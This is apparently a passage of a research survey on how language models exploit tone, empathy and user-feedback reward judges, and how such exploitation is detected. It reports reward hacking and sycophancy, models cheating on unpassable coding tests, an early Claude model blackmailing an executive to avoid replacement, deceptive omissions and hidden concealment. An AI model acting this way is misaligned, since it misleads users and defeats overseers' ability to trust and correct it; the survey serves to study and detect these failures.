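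The judge that sees the conversation was the only one usable in reinforcement learning, even though it misclassified more than two thirds of the hard cases and did worse in this table than the judge that sees only the message. The message-only judge failed badly because the policy learned to write natural-sounding replies that made no sense in the conversation, which a judge can't detect without seeing the conversation. The table didn't predict this because the hard cases were exploits of a different judge, and a policy in training learns whatever works on the current one.

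*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports similar trouble with a small Qwen model as the judge. The policy produced long, excessively polite replies that kept reaffirming what the other person had said. It also asked needless questions, repeated recent turns word for word and used brackets to fit several possible replies into one. Filters and a reward for length stopped some of these tricks but led to others. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. The judge's reward concerned dialogue in general, not just tone.

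### Comparing each reply with a reference

Test accuracy was just as misleading for Echo-N1's empathy reward. The researchers fine-tuned WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model that returns a single number, on pairs of more and less empathetic replies. It picked the better reply in 98.0% of test pairs. Their own 32-billion-parameter judge, which writes out its reasoning before choosing, scored 93.3%, although it got credit only if it chose correctly with the replies in both orders.

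When WorldPM supplied the training reward, the policy soon wrote longer and longer replies until they hit the length limit. The better replies in WorldPM's training data were usually longer, and it had learned to reward length itself. With the team's own judge, the reward rose steadily without this jump in length.

That judge compares each reply with a reference answer, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and graded as 3 out of 5, and the policy earns a point only if the judge prefers its reply. The researchers argue that this suits empathy because nobody has a reliable absolute scale for it, and a judge can more easily tell which of two replies is better. Because the reward is yes-or-no, the policy also gains nothing by padding a reply that already wins.

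They tested both ideas on WorldPM. Exploitation began after about 3,000 training samples when WorldPM scored replies alone, and after about 4,000 when it also had a reference answer. Turning the score into a yes or no also delayed exploitation. The delays are useful, but neither change made a biased reward model safe.

In simulated conversations with distressed users, Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 of 30 difficult scenarios. Qwen3-32B, the model it was trained from, succeeded in none, and Doubao 1.5 Character, a far larger commercial model, succeeded in 4. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the references for training and scored these conversations, so part of the gain may reflect a style of empathy that Gemini scores highly. On a private test of memory and common sense in conversation, scores fell from 45.5% to 34.6%. The supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning caused the drop, and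 the reward training reversed some of it.

### Listing every emotion

In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos. A formula, rather than a tone judge, set the reward by comparing the model's list of emotion words with a list from human annotators. Synonyms didn't lower the score, and each additional word was another chance to match a label, so the model learned to write long lists.

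To fix this, the researchers tried three versions of a penalty that multiplied the reward whenever the model's list was longer than the annotators'. The third column below shows each penalty for an invented case in which the annotators chose 3 words and the model listed 12.

| Penalty | Formula | Multiplier for 12 words against 3 | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 | 68.39 |
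| Mild | log 3 / log 12 | 0.44 | 68.05 |
| Medium | 3 / 12 | 0.25 | 67.79 |
| Strict | 1 / (12 − 3 + 1) | 0.10 | 67.60 |

All three stopped the long lists and lowered the test score by less than one point, though the strict version caused the reward to deteriorate during training. This was a different kind of reward, but it suggests that the same flaw could affect a tone judge whose rubric rewards each sign of empathy and has no criterion against excess. A policy could then earn full marks by apologising, sympathising, praising and reassuring in every reply.

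### When users supply the reward

A developer can ask users what they like instead of using a model to judge tone. OpenAI did so in an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

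The update included several changes, among them an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. It has published no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

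A useful signal such as user ratings can make training favor flattery if it is given too much weight. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer ahead by 0.6. The candid answer still wins by 0.1 if the ratings have half the weight of the primary reward, but the flattering answer wins by 0.2 if the weights are equal.

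OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on automated evaluations, but none of those used to decide releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because a small group of users had liked it in a trial. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing a fault in them. OpenAI has since called the launch a mistake and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the metrics look good.

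Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report measurements from a similar reward at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can respond to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict these hearts. Although the signal was user feedback, the reward model worked much like a tone judge. It gave high scores to warm, emotional language and was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

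They used it to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, along with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions that differed only in how much weight they gave to hearts, and each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
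| Score from the helpfulness reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The trained models sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers did not get longer. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end the conversation. When one user greeted the chatbot, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, mostly when the user's messages were unclear.

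Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model had learned this pattern correctly, and real users did leave more hearts, as it predicted. But hearts were a poor measure of a good conversation, and predicting them more accurately wouldn't have fixed that.

The result at the lower weight on hearts is some of the best evidence that an emotional reward can please real people with only a modest loss of helpfulness. Helpfulness fell by about 4%, compared with 16% at the higher weight, and the researchers saw none of the repeated goodbyes. The gain in hearts is uncertain, with a 95% interval from less than 1% to about 19%. It is also small in absolute terms, at roughly one extra heart for every 10,000 messages. Han and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, rewarding hearts only for answers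 that already score well on helpfulness, which might allow a goodbye when the user is leaving but not before.

### Warmth from examples alone

Users, like Arena's voters, who prefer a positive tone, may reward agreement as well as warmth. But a warm style might also make a model less accurate even when its training uses no reward. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this with supervised examples in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations to be warmer without changing the meaning or facts, then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers.

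On questions with known answers, the warm models made more mistakes than the originals:

| Questions | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Average, nothing added | 7.4 |
| User also expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User also states a false belief | 11.0 |
| User also expresses admiration for the model | 5.2 |

If a sad user asks whether the Earth is flat, for example, a warm model might agree that it is. Errors increased most on medical questions, by 8.6 points, and least on general trivia, by 4.9.

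Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals, and one improved. The warm models' answers were somewhat shorter, but adjusting for length still left a gap of 7.0 points, most of the original difference. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

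Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and candour often conflict in the human conversations that models learn from, so training on one weakens the other. If so, a tone reward could lower accuracy even when its judge measures warmth perfectly. This is an inference about reinforcement learning, since the study used no reward. The researchers propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement.

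### Simulated users with feelings

Tencent's RLVER method uses a reward with features of both a tone judge and user feedback. A language model simulates a user with a personality, a problem and a hidden aim for the conversation. After each reply, the simulator updates a score from 0 to 100 for how the user feels, and the final score divided by 100 is the reward. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) calls this reward verifiable because the simulator derives each change in the score through set reasoning steps, but a language model still does the reasoning.

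They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 such scenarios. On a test with simulated users, the best version's score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4. In casual conversation, which training didn't cover, it rose from 37.8 to 62.1. The model praised users more, and its replies showed more understanding of their situation. Its maths score fell only from 77.8 to 76.6, and its coding score rose slightly.

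The best version wrote out its thoughts before each reply. Versions without that step tended to settle on safe, generic phrases such as "You're not alone", which resemble the stock praise from the early sentiment experiments. Without the written thoughts, the policy may find a phrase that comforts almost everyone before it learns to tailor its replies to each person.

These gains are strong evidence that an emotional reward can change a model a great deal without ruining its other skills. They are weaker evidence that real people would feel better after talking to it, because by default the same language model played the users in both training and testing. The improvement partly carried over to a stricter simulated user who was more reserved about feelings, with whom the best version scored 59.6. The stable maths scores don't rule out the problem with warmth, because Ibrahim and colleagues'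 warm models also did about as well as before on standard maths tests, and their errors appeared when a user was sad or mistaken.

By default, 24.6% of RLVER's simulated users secretly want validation and hope the model will tell them they weren't to blame. To test for a side effect of training on such users, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) later retrained the same Qwen model with their share set to 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%. Each version then replied to 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had found half of the posters at fault. Two language models checked whether each reply cleared the poster without naming any fault, and their labels closely matched those of human annotators.

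Before training, the model cleared 34% of the posters who were at fault. After training with no validation-seekers, it cleared 34% to 36%. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers raised the figure by about 3 points according to one judge and 4 according to the other. The rise was only slightly smaller when at-fault posters asked to be told if they were wrong, averaging 11 points compared with 13 for those who didn't ask.

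The researchers wanted to know whether the model had become worse at recognising fault or just more willing to excuse it. They used two measures from signal-detection theory:

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of innocent posters the model clears, and F is the share of at-fault posters it clears. The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A high d′ means the model clears innocent posters much more often than at-fault ones, and a low c means it clears posters readily.

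The starting model cleared 61% of innocent posters and 34% of those at fault. That gives a d′ (how well it separates the two groups) of about 0.69 and a c (how reluctant it is to clear anyone) of about 0.07. Based on trends measured with one judge, training with 50% validation-seekers lowers c by 0.46 and raises d′ by 0.12, so the model would clear about 79% of innocent posters and half of those at fault. It still distinguished the groups at least as well as before, but it cleared both more readily.

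The policy probably became more lenient with everybody because the users' first messages gave little indication of who wanted validation, and general leniency was the easiest way to please those who did. When the researchers stated each user's aim during training, the policy cleared at least 96% of those who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others.

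The effect persisted when the researchers replaced the emotion score with a language model that rated the whole conversation from 1 to 10. This judge didn't see the user's aim, and its rubric didn't mention agreement. Among at-fault posters who asked for honesty, the gap between training with 50% validation-seekers and training with none was 13 points with this judge and 17 with the emotion score. The judge could still read the simulated users' pleased or disappointed replies, which is probably how the users' wishes affected the reward. A tone judge that scores only the model's words wouldn't have that information, though it could itself favor agreement.

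So an emotional reward doesn't have to make a model excuse everyone, at least in this set-up. It is less clear how much the model gained from the training. On EQ-Bench 3, a separate test of emotional intelligence, the starting model scored 50.3 and fifteen trained versions scored between 48 and 58, with random variation of about 4 points between runs. The runs lasted only 100 training steps and used a different simulator from the original RLVER experiments. A second starting model, Llama 3.1, also became more lenient in one run that had no validation-seekers.

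Zhang, Xie and colleagues also tested models that other teams had released after empathy training. Five of the six usable models were more likely than their starting models to clear posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. Kardia-R1 cleared 64% of them, up from 30% for its starting model. The researchers had predicted that two particular models would both show this effect, but only one clearly did. Each released model differs from its starting model in its data and training method, so these comparisons can't show that the reward caused the change.

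## Changing the wording while keeping the content

Some rewards for empathy changed what models said, making the models quicker to excuse bad behaviour. A tone reward can also change how a model words its message without changing the content. This is stylistic laundering if the developer wanted to discourage the content itself.

In the first section's invented example, a polite remark attributed to "many observers" replaces "landlords are parasites" but keeps the accusation. A judge that rewards the polite version is adequate if the developer only wanted the model to stop insulting people, but not if the developer wanted it to treat landlords fairly.

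### A two-part test

A researcher can check a judge for this weakness by having it score four versions of one answer. The invented scores below use a rubric for fair treatment of landlords, with 5 as the best score.

| Claim | Hostile wording | Polite wording |
|---|---|---|
| Landlords contribute nothing | 1 | 4 |
| Some landlords neglect repairs | 2 | 5 |

The first part of the test keeps the claim the same and changes the wording, which adds 3 points here. The second part keeps the tone the same and replaces the sweeping accusation with a fair criticism, which adds only 1 point. If these four answers formed a GRPO group, the polite accusation would have an advantage of +0.63 and the hostile but fair criticism −0.63, so training would reinforce the polite accusation.

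The fault here is that content affects the score too little. Wording can rightly have a large effect, because sometimes it is the whole problem. If an answer about a dictionary page ends with "Get it right!", deleting those words removes all the hostility, and the tone score should rise. To tell whether the problem was in the wording or the content, people could list what each version claims or implies. If the objectionable claim is on both lists, the rewrite hasn't removed it.

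Changing the wording without changing the content is difficult. Phan and colleagues give the example "While his speech was received well, it included several controversial claims". Swapping the two halves keeps both facts but leaves a better impression of the speaker. A test that compares only stated facts would treat the two sentences as equivalent.

There is little direct evidence that tone rewards cause laundering. None of the studies below ran both parts of this test on a model before and after training it with a tone reward. Most show either that judges respond to presentation or that neutral wording can carry a slant. The closest experiment used a tone judge's scores to train frustration out of Google's Gemma model, and its results are mostly evidence against concealment.

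### Judges that reward presentation

Several recent studies have in effect run the first part of the test, though their judges scored general quality rather than tone. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain-prose answers with versions that had identical content but used headings, lists and bold type. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted versions, and this bias was much larger than any effect of answer order or length.

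On a sample of 30 pairs, those four judges chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average, and the fifth judge, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. The human figure is uncertain because the sample is small, and it differs from the result in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, where people liked lists about as much as the reward models did. The size of the bias therefore depends on which readers and which answers a study uses.

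*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that answers with more diverse citations, which can make an answer seem better supported, had win rates 5 to 8 percentage points higher with four automated judges, although the judges could not look up the sources. People had a similar but weaker preference. Content still mattered to the judges, and their verdicts correlated more strongly than people's with how distinctive an answer's content was.

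Scientific ideas are harder to judge than facts, so presentation may matter more. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) introduces a benchmark that presents the same research idea in different styles, and reports that style affects how judges rate it. To reduce this effect, it proposes an add-on that identifies a text's stylistic features and guides the judge in discounting them, without retraining the judge.

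The second part of the test matters most for toxicity classifiers, which estimate how rude, abusive or threatening a text is. A developer can subtract that estimate from the reward. If the classifier relies mainly on vocabulary, a news report that quotes a slur would lose points, while a courteous paragraph arguing that some group deserves fewer rights would lose almost none. Training would then teach the model to avoid quoting slurs but do little to discourage such arguments. This is a prediction from how such a reward works, not an experimental result. A developer could check a particular classifier by giving it civil and abusive versions of both harmful and harmless claims.

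### Political slant in neutral wording

The clearest documented pattern of objectionable content in acceptable wording is covert political slant. An answer can be calm and factual and still favour one side through its caveats, its standards of evidence and its choice of whom to blame. Phan and colleagues list 38 ways of doing this, in seven categories:

| Category | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
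| Information selection | 5 | Citing only studies that support one side |
| Framing and emphasis | 8 | Burying an awkward point in the middle of a paragraph |
| Linguistic manipulation | 8 | Writing that one side "notes" and the other "claims" |
| Agency and causality | 7 | Writing "mistakes were made" without naming who made them |
| Sourcing and authority | 5 | Calling one source "respected" and another "partisan" |
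| Rhetorical deflection | 3 | Meeting a criticism with the other side's faults |
| Epistemic double standards | 2 | Demanding strong evidence from one side only |

One linguistic technique is uneven hedging. An answer might say that rent control "may help some tenants stay in their homes" but "reduces construction". Each claim is defensible, but the answer is slanted because it hedges the benefit and not the drawback. Hedging both or neither would remove the slant.

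Another technique, undercutting by conjunction, depends on which clause follows "but." "Rents stayed low, but builders warned of shortages" emphasizes the shortages, and swapping the clauses emphasizes the low rents.

A third technique is to change who gets the blame. GPT-5.5's answers about Christianity and Islam, described earlier, both discuss the treatment of women. The answer about Christianity includes "Christianity has often reinforced male authority in the family, church, and society", while the one about Islam includes "Patriarchal interpretations of religious texts have been used to restrict women's rights". The first sentence blames the religion, while the second blames interpretations of its texts and leaves out who used them. The answer about Christianity also has caveats, including that the religion inspired abolitionists, so the difference is one of degree.

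A judge that reads one answer at a time could easily miss this. The sentence about patriarchal interpretations contains nothing rude, loaded or false, and it looks slanted only beside its counterpart. This is why the researchers evaluate answers in pairs.

However, unequal treatment isn't always bias, because a fair writer will describe two subjects differently if the facts about them differ. The 50 pairs of subjects include Empathy and Logic, Jane Fonda and Clint Eastwood, and the commentators Hasan Piker and Nick Fuentes. Forcing the descriptions in a pair to match could produce false balance, which is itself one of the 38 techniques. A judge looking for so many techniques may also find one in almost any pair, though Phan and colleagues intend the list as a guide rather than a checklist.

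This work shows that neutral-sounding answers can still be slanted, but it doesn't show that a tone reward caused the slant. The answers came from released models trained on many sources of data and feedback, so the slant could have come from their pretraining text or from the preferences of human raters.

A policy would probably learn the pattern easily if a reward favoured it, since Gemini could already write covertly slanted anchors on request.

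### Stock phrases of regret and disclosure

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues at the nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) describe an experiment in which a small model learned a verbal formula. They trained models on conversations in which the assistant knows an awkward fact. For example, an executive asks whether a company's software has had any problems, and the assistant knows that it has been spreading misinformation. A truthful answer discloses the fact, and a deceptive one omits or denies it.

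The preferences came from two simulated raters, a cheap one that usually preferred deceptive answers and an expensive one that usually preferred truthful answers. A lie detector that read the model's hidden states determined which answers went to the expensive rater. A reward model was trained on the resulting preferences and then supplied the reward for training a policy.

The researchers then had GPT-4o look for patterns in the trained policies' answers. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began nearly every answer with "Unfortunately" followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", then changed the subject with "However". The Llama models showed milder patterns, such as opening with "Certainly" and closing with an offer of more information.

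Many of the small model's formulaic answers were truthful, so the phrase isn't evidence that the model was hiding anything. Hollinsworth and colleagues interpret it as a stylistic shortcut that earned high rewards whatever the content. Truthful answers in the training conversations usually break bad news, so they would tend to include expressions of regret, and a reward model could learn to reward those expressions as well as honesty. This explanation is an inference, but it could be tested directly by adding the opener to deceptive answers and checking whether the reward rises.

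One answer from a much larger Llama model looks more like laundering. An activist planning a protest against a technology company asks how the preparations are going. The assistant knows that her personal data has leaked to the company. It tells her she is doing a good job but has overlooked several factors, then mentions police patrols and counter-protesters. The reply sounds like a frank warning but omits the leak, which is the most important fact. The researchers published it as an example of deception that their lie detector missed, and they designed the simulated cheap rater to prefer such answers. The example therefore illustrates a candid-sounding omission but doesn't show how often a tone reward would produce one.

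### Calm text and a representation of desperation

In all these cases, a reader with the right information could find the problem in the text. An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 raises the possibility that a text's tone sometimes gives no sign of what is causing the model's behaviour.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had a large language model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's hidden states as it processed the stories, averaged them for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions to get one direction, or vector, per emotion. They use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that are modelled on human emotions and influenced by these representations, and they do not claim that the model feels anything.

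They then added or subtracted a vector while the model worked, much as Xu and colleagues did with the cues that biased judges. The tasks were seven programming problems whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only on the test cases.

| Vector | Subtracted (strength −0.1) | Added (strength +0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | about 5% | about 70% |
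| "Calm" | about 65% | about 10% |

*Share of attempts in which the model cheated. Strength is a fraction of the typical size of the hidden state.*

One task was to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. With the "desperate" vector added at half that strength, the model cheated every time, compared with 30% of the time normally. In the published example, it checked ten of the numbers for a regular pattern, then applied a formula that would give the wrong total if the pattern broke later in the list. Its written reasoning was methodical and showed no clear emotion. When the researchers instead subtracted "calm", the model also cheated, but it wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and wondered whether it was "supposed to CHEAT". A judge that scored only emotional tone would probably have preferred the first transcript, though the cheating was similar in both.

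In another test, an early version of the model had the chance to blackmail an executive who was about to replace it. Adding "desperate" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and the model's reasoning became frantic rather than composed.

Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express emotion might leave its internal representation of the emotion in place and teach the model to conceal it. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, calls this a form of learned deception that could spread to other behaviour. If training has this effect, rewarding a calm tone could make a model harder to monitor without making it behave better.

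That warning is a hypothesis. The experiment shows that the representation and the wording don't have to match, but the researchers produced the mismatch by altering hidden states directly. They didn't train a model to sound calm and then check its hidden states for desperation. They did find a representation of "deflected" emotion, which is active when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally provoke anger. The model therefore represents masking as a concept, which makes the hypothesis more plausible but doesn't show that a tone reward would lead the model to mask anything.

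Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, disputes the emotional interpretation, arguing that the "desperate" vector may track a situation, such as having few options left, that people happen to describe in emotional language. On this view, the calm cheating is evidence against the emotional interpretation, because a vector that caused desperation should produce desperate-sounding text. The argument fits the programming tasks better than the blackmail test, where the text did sound desperate. People can also write calmly while acting out of desperation, so calm wording doesn't rule out the emotional interpretation.

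If Peiris is right, a calm answer wouldn't be hiding an emotion, but rewarding calmness still might not change the behaviour. The model might represent its situation as hopeless and cheat, whatever its tone. Peiris proposes measuring the activation of the emotion vectors during documented cases of concealment by a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one case, the model widened a confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. If activation stayed low while other internal signs of concealment were strong, monitoring for emotion would miss such cases.

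*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) extends the search for emotion vectors to two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. This can show whether the representations exist outside Claude, but testing for masking requires training a model to sound different and comparing its internal states before and after.

### Training frustration out of Gemma

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026), which shares an author with the Claude paper, had reported such a test a month earlier. The test gave models impossible puzzles and rejected every answer. After eight rounds, more than 70% of conversations with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 contained strongly negative language. One reply included "IM BREAKING DOWN" and a long string of sad faces. Fewer than 1% of conversations with models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families were that negative.

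Claude Sonnet 4 scored each answer for frustration from 0 to 10. The researchers paired 280 frustrated answers with calm answers to the same puzzles, then used DPO to make the calm ones more likely. The judge's scores determined which answers training favoured, so this was a tone reward in the broad sense. Across the evaluations, the share of answers scoring 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%, and scores on maths and reasoning tests did not fall.

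To test whether the training had changed more than the wording, they first repeated it on only some of the model's layers. If only the wording had to change, it should have been enough to retrain the final layers, which are closest to the choice of words. But retraining from layer 40 onwards did little, while retraining only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as retraining all of them.

They also measured how strongly the hidden states pointed towards about 1,200 emotion words. They ran the original and retrained models on the same frustrated conversations, so differences in wording couldn't explain differences in the scores. In the middle layers, scores for negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal in the original model and about 0.5 in the retrained one.

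The two results suggest that the training reduced the internal representation as well as its expression, contrary to the masking hypothesis. However, both results come from one model, and the second measure can detect only states that resemble emotion words. Soligo and colleagues also suspect that Gemma can't manage its outputs strategically, since it tends to break down incoherently, but a more capable model might be able to. Even after the training, 38% of the model's continuations were highly frustrated when the researchers started it partway through a breakdown.

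One of the published training pairs shows how the judge could introduce laundering. The supposedly calm answer, with a frustration score of 0, includes the sentence "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase", then cheerfully promises that the puzzle will be solved or proved impossible. The judge apparently overlooked the distress because the rest of the answer was upbeat. One example isn't enough to tell how common this was, but if it happened often, training would favour cheerful self-reproach over composure.

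A behavioural measure would avoid that problem. *Gemma Gets Help*, a follow-up study, rejects the model's answers 20 times, then offers it the option to end the conversation or delete itself, and records how often it accepts. A model that had only learned to sound calm might still accept.

Another approach is to see how easily the old behaviour returns. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trained three models on 450 distressed answers while restricting how many parameters could change. Training 15% to 25% of a small set of added parameters was enough to bring out blatant distress in Gemma, but not in Qwen or OLMo, which don't normally show it. The same method could be used on a Gemma model already trained to stay calm. If distress returned as easily as it appeared in the original Gemma, the calmness training had probably hidden the behaviour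 rather than removed it.

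## How exploitation of a tone judge is detected

A rising score from a tone judge can mean that the policy is improving or that it is exploiting the judge. Telling the two apart requires a second measurement that isn't part of the reward. A developer can test the judge and the starting model before training, use the log to track how the answers change during training, and have people and other judges examine the finished model.

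Of the studies below, only CHERRL included a reward for tone. Wang and colleagues planted a preference for blessings in two of its training runs, and the policy exploited it in one, on health questions. The other runs and studies used different rewards or trained no model, so applying their results to tone judges is an inference.

### Before training

An audit with counterfactual pairs, which differ only in the feature under test, measures how much a judge overrates that feature. Detecting a small bias requires many pairs. Suppose a judge overrates noncommittal endings by 0.1 points on a five-point scale, and the score difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 pairs, the average difference has a standard error of 0.5/√100 = 0.05. The bias is two standard errors from zero, so a test at the usual 5% level would miss it about half the time. With 400 pairs, the test would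 almost always detect it.

A developer can't tell from the audit alone which flaw the policy will exploit, because that also depends on what the policy writes. Lyu and colleagues compared several predictors by checking how often each ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one. Exposure, which combines the judge's false-positive rate with the starting model's habits, ranked them correctly 97% of the time, and the false-positive rate alone did so 94% of the time. Ranking less accurate judges as riskier succeeded only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. Even without sampling the model, a developer can therefore learn more from auditing a judge for specific flaws than from measuring its overall accuracy.

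The researchers sampled 4,000 answers from the starting model to measure its habits, about 5% of the number a training run generates. A sample of that size would almost certainly include a pattern that occurs in one answer in a thousand, but about two thirds of the time it would miss one that occurs in one in ten thousand. The rarer pattern would still occur about eight times during training. Hedges and compliments are so common that a few hundred answers would be enough to measure them.

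The judges' false-positive rate also depended on exact wording, and the rate for one phrase could differ by up to 67 percentage points from the average for similar phrases. An audit of a tone judge should therefore use closings and caveats from the starting model's own outputs, because "Take care of yourself" may earn a different bonus from "I hope this helps".

Lyu and colleagues also forecast when exploitation would begin. In the later runs, all nine exploits whose pattern they had named correctly began within the forecast period. For three judges kept out of the original analysis, they used the lowest exposure at which exploitation had previously occurred as a threshold. This threshold correctly separated exploited from unexploited runs in eight of nine cases.

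These forecasts cover only the first exploit and only patterns on the researchers' list. A tone policy could find a phrase that nobody thought to test.

### The reward gap and the spread of a shortcut

CHERRL makes exploitation visible during training because its reward has two known parts, a clean score and a bonus of 0.5 for the planted feature. The reward gap is the average difference between the training reward and the clean score:

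reward gap = average of (training reward − clean score)

The bonus is either 0 or 0.5, so the gap is half the share of answers that earn it. A gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers earn the bonus.

The other signal, shortcut prevalence, is the share of high-scoring answers (those with a training reward of at least 0.99) that contain the planted feature. A program looks for the feature using fixed text patterns.

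To date the onset of hacking, Wang and colleagues smooth both signals over five steps and find the first step at which both reach their thresholds. Any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, so they try three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). The 12 combinations give 12 candidate steps. They take the most common one as the onset, and the earliest and latest as its range.

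In an invented run, the smoothed signals might look like this:

| Step | Reward gap | Shortcut prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.05 | 12% |
| 65 | 0.09 | 22% |
| 70 | 0.11 | 31% |
| 75 | 0.15 | 45% |

The onset falls at step 65 in two of the 12 combinations, at step 70 in six and at step 75 in four. The onset is therefore step 70, with a range of 65 to 75.

In the real health run with the tone bias, the onset was step 68, with a range of 68 to 79. The format bias spread slowly and had a range of 301 to 443, so a single onset step for that run is not very informative.

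Wang and colleagues checked the clean score against human grades and found an average error of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This error doesn't affect the reward gap, because the clean score cancels out. It matters more when deciding whether the answers became worse.

A developer with an ordinary tone judge has no clean score and doesn't know which feature to look for. The closest substitute for a clean score is a stronger judge that never supplies the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a panel of such judges to define an "exploitation rate". The panel checks the criteria that the training judge newly credits, and the rate is the share of those criteria, by weight, that the panel rejects.

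In the rent-control rubric from the first section, presenting each side's case has a weight of 2. If the training judge newly credits both cases, but the panel rejects the landlords' case because it gets only a token sentence, the exploitation rate is 2/4 = 50%.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect judges, the share of wrongly credited criteria grew from 39% to 65% under a weak judge of medical answers but didn't grow under a strong one. Even so, judges that saw no rubric preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. A stronger judge using the same rubric can catch grading mistakes but can't detect that the rubric rewards the wrong things.

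### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues also built a detection agent, a language model with tools for reading logs and running calculations. It receives each answer, prompt, training step and total reward, along with the rubric, but not the clean score or the planted feature. It compares early and late answers, proposes a possible shortcut, measures how often it appears, and narrows down when it began to spread.

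They tested it on the six runs in which the policy had exploited its judge:

| Task and planted bias | Onset (range) | Agent's estimate | Error in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | +7 |
| Health, lexical | 91 (91–95) | 86 | −5 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | −6 |
| Instructions, lexical | 116 (115–161) | 132 | +16 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | +82 |
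| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | +4 |

The specialised agent detected exploitation in every run and cost about five cents per run. Its errors totalled 120 steps, mostly from the format run, where its estimate was still within the range. When the same language model worked through Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, its errors totalled 198 steps. A simpler monitor that read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps raised no alarm on any of the health runs, including the one with the tone bias.

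These results don't show how soon the agent would raise an alarm, because it worked with complete logs and could compare the beginning of training with the end. In a live run, it would have to recognise the shortcut before it became widespread.

The false-alarm rate is also unknown, since all six runs contained exploitation. Wang and colleagues had other runs without it, including two in which the policy never exploited the planted bias, but they didn't test the agent on those. A false alarm might resemble the error of one general-purpose agent, which mistook longer answers for the exploit and dated the self-praise on health questions about 300 steps too early.

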